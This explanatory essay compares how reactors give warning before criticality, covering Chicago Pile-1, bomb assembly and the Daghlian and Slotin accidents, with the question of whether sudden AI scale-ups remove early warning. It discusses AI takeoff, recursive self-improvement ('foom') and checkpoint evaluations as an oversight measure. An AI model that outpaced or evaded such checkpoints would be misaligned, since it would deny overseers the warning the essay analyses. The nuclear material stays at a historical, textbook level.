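# Fast assembly in fission weapons as a comparison for sudden AI scale-ups

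## How a chain reaction grows, and why a slow approach gives warning

In a fission chain reaction, the splitting of one atomic nucleus causes others to split. Nuclear reactors and fission weapons both run on this reaction, and both have to cross criticality, the threshold at which it can sustain itself. Operators bring a reactor to criticality in small steps and use an instrument after each step to check how much closer they are, so they know the threshold is near before they reach it. A weapon relies on the same nuclear physics but crosses the threshold far too quickly for anyone to respond.

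Developers get more out of AI systems by training them with more computation, running more of them at once, and replacing old models with new ones. They can make each of these changes gradually or in one large jump. If some level of capability is dangerous, developers might see signs of it in advance with a gradual increase but not with a jump. How far the nuclear case supports that worry depends on where a reactor's warning comes from.

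### Fission and the multiplication factor

When a nucleus of uranium-235 absorbs a neutron, it usually splits, releasing energy and two or three new neutrons. Some of these split further nuclei, while others leak out of the core or are absorbed without causing fission. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further fissions each fission causes.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's training manual, *General Electric Systems Technology Manual* (2011), gives typical figures for a boiling-water reactor. Each slow neutron that the fuel absorbs yields 2.02 new neutrons on average. Leakage and absorption reduce that number, and fast fissions add slightly to it. Together they multiply it by about 0.495, so k is 1.00. Operators adjust k with control rods, which absorb neutrons, so pulling a rod out raises k.

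Below k = 1 the core is subcritical, and every chain of fissions dies out. A thousand neutrons at k = 0.9 leave 900 in the next generation, then 810, then 729, and about 350 after ten generations. At k = 1 the core is critical, and the number of neutrons holds steady. Above 1 it is supercritical, and each generation is larger than the last.

How much a supercritical reaction grows each second also depends on the neutron generation time, the average time from one fission to the fissions it causes. More than 99 percent of the neutrons, called prompt neutrons, come out within about 10⁻¹³ seconds of the split. The rest, called delayed neutrons, come from radioactive fragments that fission leaves behind and appear a fraction of a second to minutes later. They make up 0.65 percent of the neutrons from uranium-235 fission and 0.21 percent from plutonium-239 fission, according to the US Department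 of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)* (1993), a training text for reactor staff.

The small share of delayed neutrons determines how fast the chain reaction in a reactor grows. In the Department of Energy's worked example, a prompt generation takes 5 × 10⁻⁵ seconds and a delayed one 12.5 seconds. Weighting the two by their shares gives an average of about 0.08 seconds, some 1,600 times the prompt figure. If k is 1.001, a reaction at the average generation time goes through about twelve generations in a second and grows by a little over 1 percent. At the prompt generation time, it would go through 20,000 generations and grow nearly 500-million-fold. In a more extreme example from the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) training material, power on prompt neutrons alone would rise by a factor of 2 × 10⁸⁶ in one second.

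Delayed neutrons slow the reaction only while it depends on them. Once k exceeds 1 by more than the delayed share, prompt neutrons alone can sustain the reaction, and the core is called prompt critical. Early designers allowed for this. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, Smyth describes an experiment that put the delayed share for uranium at 1.0 percent, give or take 0.2. A typical pile, the early word for a reactor, would have a k of only 1.01 with every control removed, and a single rod would change k by 0.002. On those figures, one rod could shift k by about a fifth of the delayed share, which Smyth considered easy to control.

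### What a neutron source reveals below the threshold

Delayed neutrons give operators time to act once a reaction is growing, but the warning before the threshold comes from neutrons that a source keeps supplying to the subcritical core. One source is uranium-238, which occasionally splits without any outside cause. In *Supplement to Chapter 9 of Reactor Physics Fundamentals*, Groh (2004) estimated that the 86 tonnes of uranium-238 in a freshly fuelled CANDU reactor, a Canadian design that uses natural uranium, undergo roughly 590,000 spontaneous fissions a second. That keeps about 1,300 neutrons in the core at any moment. Instruments have difficulty detecting so few, so operators often install a stronger source.

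Let S be the number of neutrons that the source adds in each generation. Start with an empty core and switch the source on. The count in the first generation is S. In the second the source adds another S, while the first batch has produced kS by fission, so the count is S + kS. The third generation holds S + kS + k²S, and after n generations the count N is

N = S(1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹).

Multiply both sides by k, subtract the result from the original, and nearly every term cancels. What remains is N(1 − k) = S(1 − kⁿ), or

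N = S(1 − kⁿ)/(1 − k).

When k is below 1, kⁿ shrinks towards zero over successive generations, and the count settles at S/(1 − k). The factor 1/(1 − k), called the subcritical amplification, is 10 at k = 0.9, 100 at k = 0.99 and 1,000 at k = 0.999. No chain sustains itself at any of these values, but chains last longer as k rises, so more of them run at once.

The NRC's manual gives the example of a source that adds 100 neutrons per generation to a core at k = 0.9. The count goes 100, 190, 271, 344, with each gain smaller than the one before, until it levels off at 1,000. At that point, fission supplies 900 neutrons in each generation and the source supplies the other 100.

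The settled count therefore doubles each time the remaining distance to k = 1 halves, a rule operators can use without knowing S. Exam questions for reactor operators from the NRC (2020) test this rule. In one question, k rises from 0.8 to 0.95, which halves the distance twice, from 0.2 to 0.05, so a count rate of 100 per second settles at 400.

Very little happens at the threshold itself. NRC's manual takes a core that has settled at 2,000 neutrons and raises k to exactly 1. The count then climbs by 100 per generation, which is only the source's contribution, and according to the manual an operator can hardly tell from this that the reactor is critical. Operators usually pull the rods slightly further and look for a count that keeps rising while the rods stand still. Groh likewise finds no sudden change at k = 1. For about the first half minute after a small addition, a nearly critical core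 and a slightly supercritical one respond in much the same way. The useful information comes before the crossing, and anyone who waited for a distinct signal at that moment would probably miss it.

### Predicting the critical point from the inverse of the count

The inverse of the count is much easier to use than the count itself, which heads for infinity and so has no value on a graph that marks the threshold. The settled count is S/(1 − k), so its inverse is (1 − k)/S, which falls in a straight line as k rises and reaches zero at k = 1. An operator with a few points on that line can extend it with a ruler to see where it meets the axis.

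The US Department of Energy's *DOE Fundamentals Handbook Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory* (1993) gives an example in which operators withdraw control rods two inches at a time. The first three columns below come from the handbook. The last column is a straight-line extrapolation from the two most recent readings.

| Rods withdrawn (inches) | Counts per second | Starting count ÷ current count | Critical position the line predicts (inches) |
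|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1.000 | – |
| 2 | 55 | 0.909 | 22.0 |
| 4 | 67 | 0.746 | 13.2 |
| 6 | 86 | 0.581 | 13.1 |
| 8 | 120 | 0.417 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 192 | 0.260 | 13.3 |
| 12 | 500 | 0.100 | 13.2 |

By the four-inch mark, the count has risen only from 50 to 67, but the line already extrapolates to about 13 inches, which is the answer the Department of Energy gives. The operators still have nine inches of travel in which to slow down.

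The first forecast, 22 inches, is far too high, which is the dangerous direction for an error. The line is straight when plotted against k, but the operators are plotting it against rod position, and an inch of travel does not always add the same amount to k. A rod has the most effect where neutrons are most plentiful, usually well inside the core, so the first inches tend to do little. A forecast based on two early readings can therefore greatly overestimate the remaining travel, and it takes several readings to correct it.

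Enrico Fermi's team brought the first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, to criticality in 1942 by measured steps of this kind. Idaho National Laboratory lists the method among the measurements common to every reactor design it assessed, regardless of type, period or country. Operators also calculate the expected critical position before they begin. If the readings point to a different position, they learn while the core is still subcritical that it is not performing as designed.

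### Why speed hides the signal

Everything in the previous section relies on settled counts, so the handbook's operators waited at each position before recording the count. The count reaches its final level only once the term kⁿ in the formula has faded. Near the threshold, that term fades very slowly, so the operators need to wait longer.

Groh's rule of thumb is that the count comes within 1 percent of its final value once kⁿ falls below 0.01. That takes 44 generations at k = 0.9, 459 at k = 0.99 and 4,603 at k = 0.999. The number of generations grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − k), as the amplification does, so the most informative readings about the threshold also take the longest to arrive. Groh allows about 0.2 seconds per generation, including delayed neutrons, which makes the waits roughly 9 seconds, a minute and a half, and 15 minutes. The Department of Energy gives one to two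 minutes as typical for a start-up, and longer close to criticality.

In one of Groh's cases, adding 0.03 to k in a core that starts at 0.6 raises the power by about 8 percent, and the rise ends almost at once. In another, adding 0.0003, a hundredth as much, to a core that starts at 0.9985 raises the power by about 25 percent over several minutes.

Now suppose someone raises k without waiting for the count to settle. The core has a source of one neutron per generation and starts at k = 0.9 with a settled count of 10. In every generation, k rises by 0.01, and the new count is the previous count times the new k, plus one from the source.

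| k | Actual count | Count after a slow approach | k inferred by assuming the count has settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.900 |
| 0.92 | 10.3 | 12.5 | 0.903 |
| 0.94 | 10.9 | 16.7 | 0.909 |
| 0.96 | 11.9 | 25.0 | 0.916 |
| 0.98 | 13.3 | 50.0 | 0.925 |
| 0.99 | 14.2 | 100.0 | 0.930 |
| 1.00 | 15.2 | no limit | 0.934 |

At k = 0.99, one step from the threshold, the count is about 14, where a slow approach would have shown 100. An observer who took the 14 for a settled reading would infer that k was about 0.93 and that most of the distance to the threshold remained. A line drawn through the inverse counts at 0.98 and 0.99 would also overestimate the distance, putting criticality about fifteen steps ahead instead of one.

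Every count in this example is correct. If the operator stopped at k = 0.99, the number would keep climbing, but it would take more than 200 further generations to reach 90. The whole ramp lasts nine generations, which is about three-quarters of a second at the average generation time in the Department of Energy's example and less than half a millisecond at the prompt generation time.

An observer who understood the process could in principle calculate k from two successive counts, even during a fast approach. The new count equals k times the old count plus S, so k = (new count − S)/old count. With the figures above, that is (14.2 − 1)/13.3, or 0.99, which is correct. The calculation requires the strength of the source, which the Department of Energy describes as difficult or impossible to determine in most reactors. It also requires an accurate count for every generation. The handbook's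 detector began at 50 counts per second, which at the prompt generation time is one count every 400 generations. The obstacle is therefore partly the speed of the approach and partly the crudeness of the instrument, and a better instrument would recover some of the information lost to speed.

### Three conditions for a warning

A warning here means a sign that people can measure before a threshold is crossed, early enough to act on it. The reactor provides one because three conditions are all met.

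1. **Some signal grows below the threshold.** The settled count rises as 1/(1 − k), and it does so while every chain of fissions still dies out. If the count stayed flat until k = 1 and only then took off, patience would gain the operators nothing.
2. **A source and an instrument reveal the signal.** Amplification needs something to amplify. Without an installed source, the Department of Energy warns, operators may pull the rods past the critical point while the neutron level is still too low for the instruments to register, and by the time a reading appears the power may be rising uncontrollably.
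3. **There is time to read the signal between steps.** The count has to settle, someone has to look at it, and whoever looks must be able to stop the next step.

To give warning, an approach needs small steps as well as a slow pace. Suppose a core sits at k = 0.95 for a week, with a settled neutron count, and the next movement of the rods takes it to 1.01. That single step takes the core from apparent safety to above prompt criticality. Earlier readings might still have helped if the operators had extrapolated from them and knew how much the next movement would add to k. Otherwise, the first evidence comes after the core has passed prompt criticality. Groh calculates that adding 0.008 to k in a core that is already critical, which is enough to make it prompt critical, raises power by 5,000 percent in under a second.

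The conditions can also fail separately. Without a neutron source, operators may be unable to see the approach to criticality, however slow the start-up is. Even an excellent source and detector give no usable warning if k changes faster than the count can follow. This is the case in weapons, because assembling the fissile material (bringing it into an arrangement in which k exceeds 1) takes less time than a person needs to read an instrument and respond.

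### The same question about AI

Modern AI models are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers by running the model on enormous quantities of text and other data and correcting it a little each time. The standard measure of the size of this effort is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation.

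Raw operation counts are a poor way to compare models from different years, because researchers keep finding methods that get the same performance from fewer operations. Effective compute adjusts for this. If a new algorithm lets a developer match last year's model with half the operations, then the same number of operations this year counts as twice as much effective compute. A developer can therefore make a large jump in effective compute without buying more chips.

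Once training ends, the developer can run many instances of the finished model, called copies. Copies share the same trained numbers but can work on different tasks, and starting another thousand of them requires hardware but no further training. A model generation is a new model that replaces its developer's previous best, and is unrelated to the neutron generations above. A new model generation usually combines more compute with better methods, so several things change together.

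An AI system, or a population of them, might change a great deal in one step through a sudden increase in training compute, the launch of very many copies, or the release of a new model generation. The usual proposal for keeping the effects of each step observable is a checkpoint test, an evaluation that a developer must carry out after a set increase in compute, time or capability. The test serves the same purpose as the pause between control rod withdrawals in a reactor.

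Nobody has defined a k for AI, and no formula like 1/(1 − k) connects a test score to the distance from a dangerous capability. But the three conditions for a warning do not depend on that formula, so they can also be applied to a sudden scale-up. Something measurable must grow before the dangerous capability arrives. Tests that would reveal this precursor, as a neutron source does, must exist, and someone must run them. The developer must also stop at intermediate points for long enough to read the results and, if they are bad, call off the next step. A jump in compute, a large number of new copies or a new model generation would remove a warning only if slower progress would have met all three conditions and the jump breaks at least one of them.

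## The first reactor, 1942: an approach in small, measured steps

Nobody had yet produced a self-sustaining chain reaction when Enrico Fermi's group began stacking graphite bricks under a University of Chicago sports stand in November 1942. The finished stack, Chicago Pile-1, went critical on 2 December. Its builders had been certain the night before that it would, and more than a week earlier they had a fair idea of how tall the stack needed to be.

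### Counting neutrons as the pile grew

Natural uranium can sustain a chain reaction only with a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down so that they split uranium-235 more readily. Fermi's group used graphite, with lumps of uranium spaced through it in a regular grid. In 1941 it was unclear whether any such grid could reach k = 1. The first large test, at Columbia University, gave a k of 0.87 even after correcting for neutrons that leaked out, so a pile built that way could not have sustained a chain reaction at any size.

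The test piles were too small to go critical, so the physicists had to infer k. They put a neutron source at the base, measured how quickly the number of neutrons fell with height, and calculated k for a pile so large that none would leak out. Fermi's report, *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952), gives 1.03 and 1.04 for uranium oxide in two grades of graphite, and 1.07 for uranium metal. The group built thirty subcritical piles before the full-sized one, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982).

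Those results showed that a large enough pile would work, but gave only a rough idea of how large. The builders therefore kept counting neutrons as they stacked. A counter in a slot gave frequent readings, and every night they left an indium foil near the centre of the pile and measured the next morning how radioactive the neutrons had made it. Spontaneous fission in the uranium supplied enough neutrons for these measurements.

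To adjust the inverse count for the pile's growing size, Fermi plotted the square of the pile's effective radius divided by the count. This ratio falls to zero at criticality. The first three columns below come from his report, and the last is a straight-line extrapolation from each row and the one above it.

| Layers | Counts per minute | Radius squared ÷ count | Critical layer the line predicts |
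|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | – |
| 25 | 148 | 270 | 47.5 |
| 33 | 345 | 178 | 48.5 |
| 41 | 850 | 98 | 50.8 |
| 47 | 1,940 | 52 | 53.8 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54.7 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 55.8 |

Fermi's curve reached zero at about layer 56, and later accounts put the crossing between layers 56 and 57. With less than half the pile built, extrapolating with a ruler would already have predicted the crossing to within nine layers. The early forecasts erred on the safe side by putting the crossing too early, probably because the upper layers of a rounded pile are smaller and each adds less to k.

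Someone with the same counts but no theory would have made a worse prediction. The count grew 2.8-fold between layers 51 and 54, and the same growth over the next three layers would have given about 35,000 at layer 57. Fermi's table lists the count for that layer as "divergent" rather than giving a number.

Well before the pile was large enough to go critical, the builders put strips of neutron-absorbing cadmium into slots in it. Any one strip was enough to keep the pile subcritical. Once a day, they took the strips out, with precautions, to check their progress. On the evening of 1 December, with layer 57 in place, the crew leaders Walter Zinn and Herbert Anderson took measurements and concluded that the pile would sustain a chain reaction if they removed the cadmium. They locked the strips in place and waited for Fermi.

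Smyth records that the large pile went critical at three-quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates called for. Fermi concluded that the earlier experiments with small piles had put k too low by 0.003 or 0.004, about half the delayed neutron share of 0.0065. The loss of k through leakage falls with the square of the radius, so his figures roughly imply that the full planned sphere would have had a k of about 1.009 with the cadmium out, which is past prompt criticality. The crew stopped about one layer beyond the critical point because they were counting neutrons as they built.

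### The rods come out

On the morning of 2 December, Fermi stood on a balcony with the instruments while George Weil, a young physicist, handled the last control rod on the floor below. At 10:37 Weil pulled it out until thirteen feet remained inside. The counters clicked faster. Fermi pointed to a spot on the chart and said the pen would level off there, and within a few minutes it did.

Weil pulled the rod out another foot, then six inches at 11:00, and moved it twice more by 11:25. Fermi correctly predicted the effect each time, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. With each prediction, he tested his estimate of k while the pile was still subcritical.

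Shortly after 11:35 an automatic safety rod slammed into the pile because its trip level was too low. Fermi sent everyone to lunch. At 2:50 the team withdrew the control rod another foot, the pen ran off the paper, and they changed the scale. At 3:20 Weil moved the rod six inches and the count levelled off again. Before the rod came out another foot, Fermi told Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago project, that this time the trace would keep climbing and "not level off."

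Even then he checked the result before announcing it. He worked out the rate of rise over a minute, again about a minute later, and again three minutes after that. A constant rate meant that the reaction was sustaining itself.

The team had also prepared for Fermi to be wrong. Besides the automatic rod, there was a weighted emergency rod on a rope, and Norman Hilberry stood ready to cut the rope with an axe. Three men waited above the pile, ready to flood it with a cadmium solution. Argonne National Laboratory quotes Hilberry as saying he "felt silly as hell" because everyone knew the science was right. But the U.S. Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* quotes the government's official historians, who called the test a "gamble" with "a possibly catastrophic experiment" in a crowded city.

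### How fast the pile grew, and how much margin it had

*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* (2025) gives a popular account of what followed. It is an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In their account, k reached 1.0006 and the radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, which is 14 doublings, or a rise of about 16,000-fold.

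The value of k is sound, since Fermi and Smyth both give 1.0006 for the pile with every absorber removed. The figure of 16,000 seems to have been calculated rather than measured. Fermi reports that the count doubled about every minute with all the cadmium out, which would multiply it by 268 million over 28 minutes. The average generation time of 0.08 seconds from the previous section gives a doubling time of about 90 seconds.

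The pile's power, which reached roughly half a watt that afternoon, provides a separate check. By Fermi's conversion from counts to power, half a watt is only about 175 times the reading at layer 54. A 16,000-fold rise to half a watt would have had to start at about 130 counts a minute, a level the pile had passed before it was half built. The 3:25 time for criticality may be wrong. A footnote in the U.S. Department of Energy history changes it to 3:36, only 17 minutes before the shutdown at 3:53. Doubling every two minutes for 17 minutes gives a rise of about 360-fold, which is much easier to reconcile with half a watt.

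The margin remains after these corrections. With the modern figure for delayed neutrons, the pile would have become prompt critical at a k of about 1.0065, and 1.0006 is less than a tenth of the way there from 1. Because 1.0006 was the value with no cadmium left in the pile, pulling out a rod could not have raised k any higher. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Fermi with knowing better than to pull the rod out further, but it was the decision to stop adding layers that preserved the margin.

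### Why a runaway pile would not have been a bomb

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe the 0.65 percent as the margin between a reactor and a nuclear explosion, and say that a reactor which goes that much further "explodes". This confuses prompt criticality, where the chain reaction can run on prompt neutrons alone, with a nuclear explosion. Prompt criticality is necessary for a weapon, as *Critical Assemblies* (2021), a history of early Los Alamos experiments, explains, but it is not sufficient.

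Neutrons in a graphite pile have to bounce through the moderator for something like a thousandth of a second before they are likely to cause fission. In a weapon, fast neutrons cause fission within nanoseconds. A prompt-critical pile would therefore heat up and melt or break apart after using only a tiny fraction of its fuel. Once the uranium and graphite were out of position, k would drop below 1 and the chain reaction would stop. Bomb designers have to overcome the same tendency of the material to blow itself apart too early.

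A runaway reaction in Chicago could still have been terrible. Yudkowsky and Soares describe burning graphite, molten uranium and an exclusion zone in the city elsewhere in the piece. The closest real case is Chernobyl in 1986, where a surge in a far more powerful graphite-moderated reactor led to a steam explosion, a fire and widespread contamination, but not a nuclear detonation.

### Yudkowsky's two lessons from the pile

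Yudkowsky first used the pile as a comparison in 2008, while arguing with the economist Robin Hanson about whether AI would advance suddenly. His essay *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* argues that a regular process can still produce an abrupt change. Neutrons behave the same way at a k of 1.0006 as at 0.9994, but their number keeps growing at the higher value and levels off at the lower one. He writes that assuming 57 layers would behave much like 56 would have put students at the University of Chicago in danger.

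For an AI that can improve itself, the equivalent of k would be the number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. Yudkowsky does not expect such an AI to grow at the smooth, calculable rate of a uranium pile, because the same kind of fission can happen over and over, but nobody can make the same improvement twice to the same line of code.

His example is less dangerous than he makes it sound. The step from 0.9994 to 1.0006 is less than a fifth of the distance from criticality to prompt criticality. If a crew had taken it unknowingly, the pile's power would have doubled every minute or two. Starting from half a watt, it would have taken about half an hour to reach a megawatt, even if nothing slowed it down. That is dangerous if no one is there, but anyone watching a counter could have pushed a cadmium strip back in.

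One reader of the 2008 essay thought the story counted against Yudkowsky. Fermi had made a precise prediction from a well-tested model, and in this debate Hanson claimed to have the model, while Yudkowsky was warning people not to trust it. Another reader replied that Hanson had only drawn a rough line through a few historical events, but that Yudkowsky had not produced a mathematical model either. The second reader seems right, since neither man could predict when a jump would happen the way Fermi predicted the layer at which the pile would go critical.

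By 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares were emphasizing Fermi's understanding of the threshold more than the threshold itself. They point out that the pile had no containment building and stood in the middle of a major city. They argue that nothing went wrong because Fermi understood the process: "Disaster was avoided by understanding, not by safety theater." They accept that he could have been mistaken, as the designers of Castle Bravo were. That American hydrogen bomb test had three times the expected yield because its designers had overlooked how one form of lithium would react. Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody understands AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood fission, and that inspectors and rulebooks would therefore not help much.

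They are right that the counts meant little without the theory, as the forecast of 35,000 for layer 57 illustrates, but they undervalue the measurements. Fermi's understanding included an error in k about half as large as the margin to prompt criticality, and the counts taken during construction revealed it. The safety equipment also had a practical use. Fermi reports that an automatic device ended the first run, although the government histories say that he gave the order himself.

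AI developers could be in an intermediate position, with plenty of measurements but only a partial theory. How much warning they get from this depends largely on how well small training runs predict the behaviour of larger ones, which a later section covers.

### "One hour earlier"

The pile came up again in September 2021, in a written exchange between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds* had argued that incredibly powerful AI would follow AI that was "merely very powerful", so the world would already be changing fast before the most dangerous systems arrived. Yudkowsky replied that such statements are often true, but not in the way people picture them. He gave the example that there was an almost critical pile before the first critical one, "one hour earlier".

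He objects that a predecessor can share nearly all of a later system's technology and have almost none of its effects. Chimpanzees have most of the machinery of the human brain, he says, but they have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also expects the decisive system to be an odd prototype at the edge of a large field, as the pile was in military research. Heavy spending elsewhere in that research would not have produced a close predecessor to the pile.

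Christiano argues that when many well-funded groups are working on a technology, somebody will usually build a slightly worse version first, because it is already worth having. He applies this to what Yudkowsky calls "foom", an AI's rapid improvement of itself. If some system could foom in a day, he argues, then years earlier there was one that could do it in a month, and that one would have taken off first. He expects AI to speed up AI research in stages, with the time for each doubling shrinking from perhaps a year to six months and then three.

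The Chicago records support each of them on a different quantity. Yudkowsky is right about output. By Fermi's conversion, the pile at layer 54 was producing about three-thousandths of a watt, spread through hundreds of tonnes of material, which was too little heat for anyone to feel or use. An investor waiting for a weak but useful reactor would have seen nothing until after the pile passed the threshold.

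"One hour earlier" badly understates the warning, though. A photograph from 24 November, eight days before the pile went critical, shows the crew at about layer 29, and the neutron counts already pointed to criticality near layer 50. Experiments with small piles had begun more than a year before that. But only people who had neutron counters and knew what to plot could see the warning.

The pile also went through something like Christiano's slower stage. Smyth reports that the neutron intensity took about four hours to double with the control rod one centimetre past the critical position. With all the cadmium out, it took a minute or two. The reaction grows slowly over a range of rod positions between those where it dies away and those where it grows quickly, and an operator who moves the rod a centimetre at a time will find that range. Even Fermi's final pull of a foot was small enough to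 give him several minutes to calculate with his slide rule.

Whether AI developers would pass through such a range slowly enough to notice it depends on the size of their steps. Christiano conceded that his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if the world went from having spent $100 billion on AI research in total to spending $1 trillion in a single year. That would be like adding the last twenty layers of the pile between one night's foil measurement and the next.

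## Bombs and laboratory accidents: assembly faster than anyone could respond

Fermi's crew could leave the pile overnight between layers without losing anything. The designers of a fission weapon could not allow a pause near criticality, so they had to take the material across the threshold in one movement. The physicists who tested weapon cores by hand meant to go slowly, but in 1945 and 1946 two of them each pushed a core past the threshold with a single slip and died.

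### Why a weapon has to cross criticality quickly

A weapon's fissile material starts subcritical, and assembly raises k well above 1. The higher k is when the chain reaction starts, the more of the material splits before the heat forces it apart. If a stray neutron starts the reaction before assembly is complete, when k is only slightly above 1, the heat melts or scatters the material after a tiny fraction of it has split. Physicists call this predetonation. It gives a feeble explosion and wastes material that is very hard to produce.

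The outcome depends on how long the parts take to come together, how long the first neutron takes to arrive, and how long the reaction takes to grow once it has started. Growth is by far the quickest. *Criticality Safety* is a talk on the early accidents by Malenfant, who once led the critical experiments group at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first bombs. Malenfant points out that nuclear reactions happen in microseconds, and that a microsecond is to a second roughly what a second is to ten days.

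On that scale even fast parts barely move once a chain reaction has begun, so designers have to finish assembly before a neutron starts one. They can assemble the material faster or reduce the number of stray neutrons. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports, for example, that in December 1943 the physicist Emilio Segrè found that cosmic rays, particles from space, accounted for some of the stray neutrons in his measurements. Without those neutrons, the uranium parts would not have to come together as quickly as the designers had thought.

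### Thin Man and the switch to implosion

Los Alamos first planned to use a gun, which would fire one subcritical piece of fissile material into another. The uranium version became Little Boy, the Hiroshima bomb, and the plutonium version was code-named Thin Man. The alternative was implosion, in which surrounding explosives drive the material inward. According to the Department of Energy, the gun seemed so simple and practical that William "Deke" Parsons, who ran the ordnance work, gave implosion a low priority.

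Plutonium was the problem. Glenn Seaborg, whose team had discovered the element, warned that some of the plutonium left in a reactor would absorb extra neutrons and become plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously far more often than plutonium-239, releasing neutrons each time. The earliest samples were made in a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, and contained very little plutonium-240. In April 1944, Segrè's group tested plutonium from a reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and found a much higher rate of spontaneous fission.

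A neutron would now be very likely to start the reaction in a gun too early. Atomic Archive describes the two pieces as melting before they came together. A faster gun might have worked in principle, but it would have been too long for any bomber. On 17 July 1944 the project's leaders gave up on the plutonium gun. That same month, according to Atomic Archive, laboratory director J. Robert Oppenheimer reorganized Los Alamos around implosion, with one division to design the bomb and another to develop the explosives. Implosion brings the material together much faster than a gun, so it could finish before a neutron was likely to appear, even in reactor-made plutonium.

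Spontaneous fission helped Fermi's crew by giving them neutrons to count while the pile was still subcritical. In bomb material, a settled neutron count would also rise as k approached 1, but weapon designers deliberately prevent this warning. They minimize the neutrons from spontaneous fission that would make the rise visible, and they make assembly too fast for a count to settle or for anyone to respond.

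### Warnings the programme had before the bombs

The people who built the bombs had several years of warning about what fission could do. A British government committee concluded in July 1941 that an atomic bomb was feasible and might be ready as early as 1943. The measurements that ended Thin Man came more than a year before the first plutonium bomb test in July 1945. Those measurements also show how a small early sample can mislead. The tests on the cyclotron's plutonium were sound, but that plutonium lacked an impurity that forms when plutonium is made in a reactor.

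Los Alamos physicists also used Fermi's method to learn how far pieces of bomb material were from criticality. *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (2021) is a history of this work ("25" and "49" were the wartime codes for uranium-235 and plutonium-239). In the spring of 1945, a small plutonium sphere raised the neutron count from a source by about 20 percent, the first recorded measurement of amplification in plutonium. In other experiments, physicists built up cubes of a uranium compound inside various neutron reflectors and used the inverse count to predict the critical size. The history compares the predictions for four of these reflectors with modern computer simulations, and they agree to within about 12 percent.

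Although the device itself gave no warning, there were plenty of warnings during the programme that produced it. Only people inside the programme received them. Almost everyone else learned about fission weapons on 6 August 1945, the day of the Hiroshima bombing.

### The Dragon: a prompt chain reaction on purpose

Otto Frisch, one of the physicists who first explained fission, proposed a machine to produce a chain reaction on prompt neutrons alone, which nobody had yet demonstrated. The machine dropped a slug of uranium through a hole in a larger uranium assembly. For about a thousandth of a second, as the slug passed through, k was high enough for prompt neutrons to sustain the reaction. The number of neutrons could rise as much as a trillion-fold in that time, according to a laboratory report that Malenfant quotes. Richard Feynman said the idea was like tickling the tail of a sleeping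 dragon, and the machine became known as the Dragon.

Nobody had to react in time to stop the burst, because the slug was already on its way out when it began. But the experimenters could not fully control the size of each burst. As Malenfant explains in *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents* (1996), the neutron source was weak and the slug moved quickly, so the moment when a neutron started the reaction varied from drop to drop. Weapon designers faced the same uncertainty.

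A typical burst produced about 10¹¹ fissions. The last burst, on 11 February 1945, produced about 6 × 10¹⁵, or 60,000 times as many. The heat made the uranium blister and swell. *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* lists it as the world's first criticality accident, although it injured no one and the experimenters had intended to pass prompt criticality.

The second accident on that list happened in June 1945, while a crew was filling a tank with water around a plastic box of uranium. The box leaked, and the uranium went supercritical before the tank was full. The water then boiled inside the box and drained from the tank, which ended the reaction. The crew used the same uranium again three days later. At the time, nobody classed either event as a criticality accident.

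### Daghlian: a warning read correctly

The two fatal accidents involved the same plutonium core, which Los Alamos had made for a third bomb and no longer needed after Japan surrendered. On the night of 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian was working alone, stacking tungsten carbide bricks around the core to finish an experiment from earlier that day. The bricks reflected escaping neutrons back into the plutonium, so each one raised k.

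According to *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000), Los Alamos's history of such events, Daghlian was moving the final brick over the stack when the neutron counters beside him showed that adding it would make the assembly supercritical. He started to pull it back, but it slipped from his hand and landed on the centre of the stack, taking the core past prompt criticality. He pushed the brick off and then took the stack apart. He had received a dose of about 510 rem, and he died 28 days later. A guard in the building received about 50 rem.

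Daghlian's instruments worked, he understood them, and he acted on what they showed. He could tell from the counters that he should not place the brick, but they could not help once he had dropped it, because the fall raised k far faster than he could respond. McLaughlin and colleagues think the brick may have stayed in place for several seconds. Six weeks later, staff rebuilt the stack to determine his radiation dose. They took it above criticality again, about 60 percent of the way from critical to prompt critical.

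The laboratory responded by forbidding people to do such experiments alone, but it still let them assemble cores by hand. Paxton (1981) writes in *Thirty-Five Years at Pajarito Canyon Site* that the work continued in the same way because it was urgent.

### Slotin: no time for a warning

By May 1946 Louis Slotin was in charge of the critical assembly work and about to leave for the bomb tests at Bikini Atoll. On 21 May a colleague, Alvin Graves, asked him to demonstrate the technique. Raemer Schreiber, who was working across the room, described the afternoon in a report a week later, which Malenfant reprints. Slotin said he could do it "in about two minutes". Schreiber joked that he would leave if Slotin did it that fast but stay if he took half an hour. In *The blue flash*, Wellerstein (2016) suspects that the lack of planning and the audience made a mistake more likely.

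The core sat in a lower shell of beryllium, another good neutron reflector, and Slotin lowered an upper shell over it. One edge of the upper shell rested on the lower one, and a screwdriver blade held up the other side. As the gap narrowed, fewer neutrons escaped and k rose. Then the screwdriver slipped and the shells closed. Schreiber turned round at a noise or a sudden movement, saw a blue flash and felt a wave of heat. Slotin flipped the upper shell off. He received about 2,100 rem and died nine days later. The other seven people in the room received between 37 and 360 rem.

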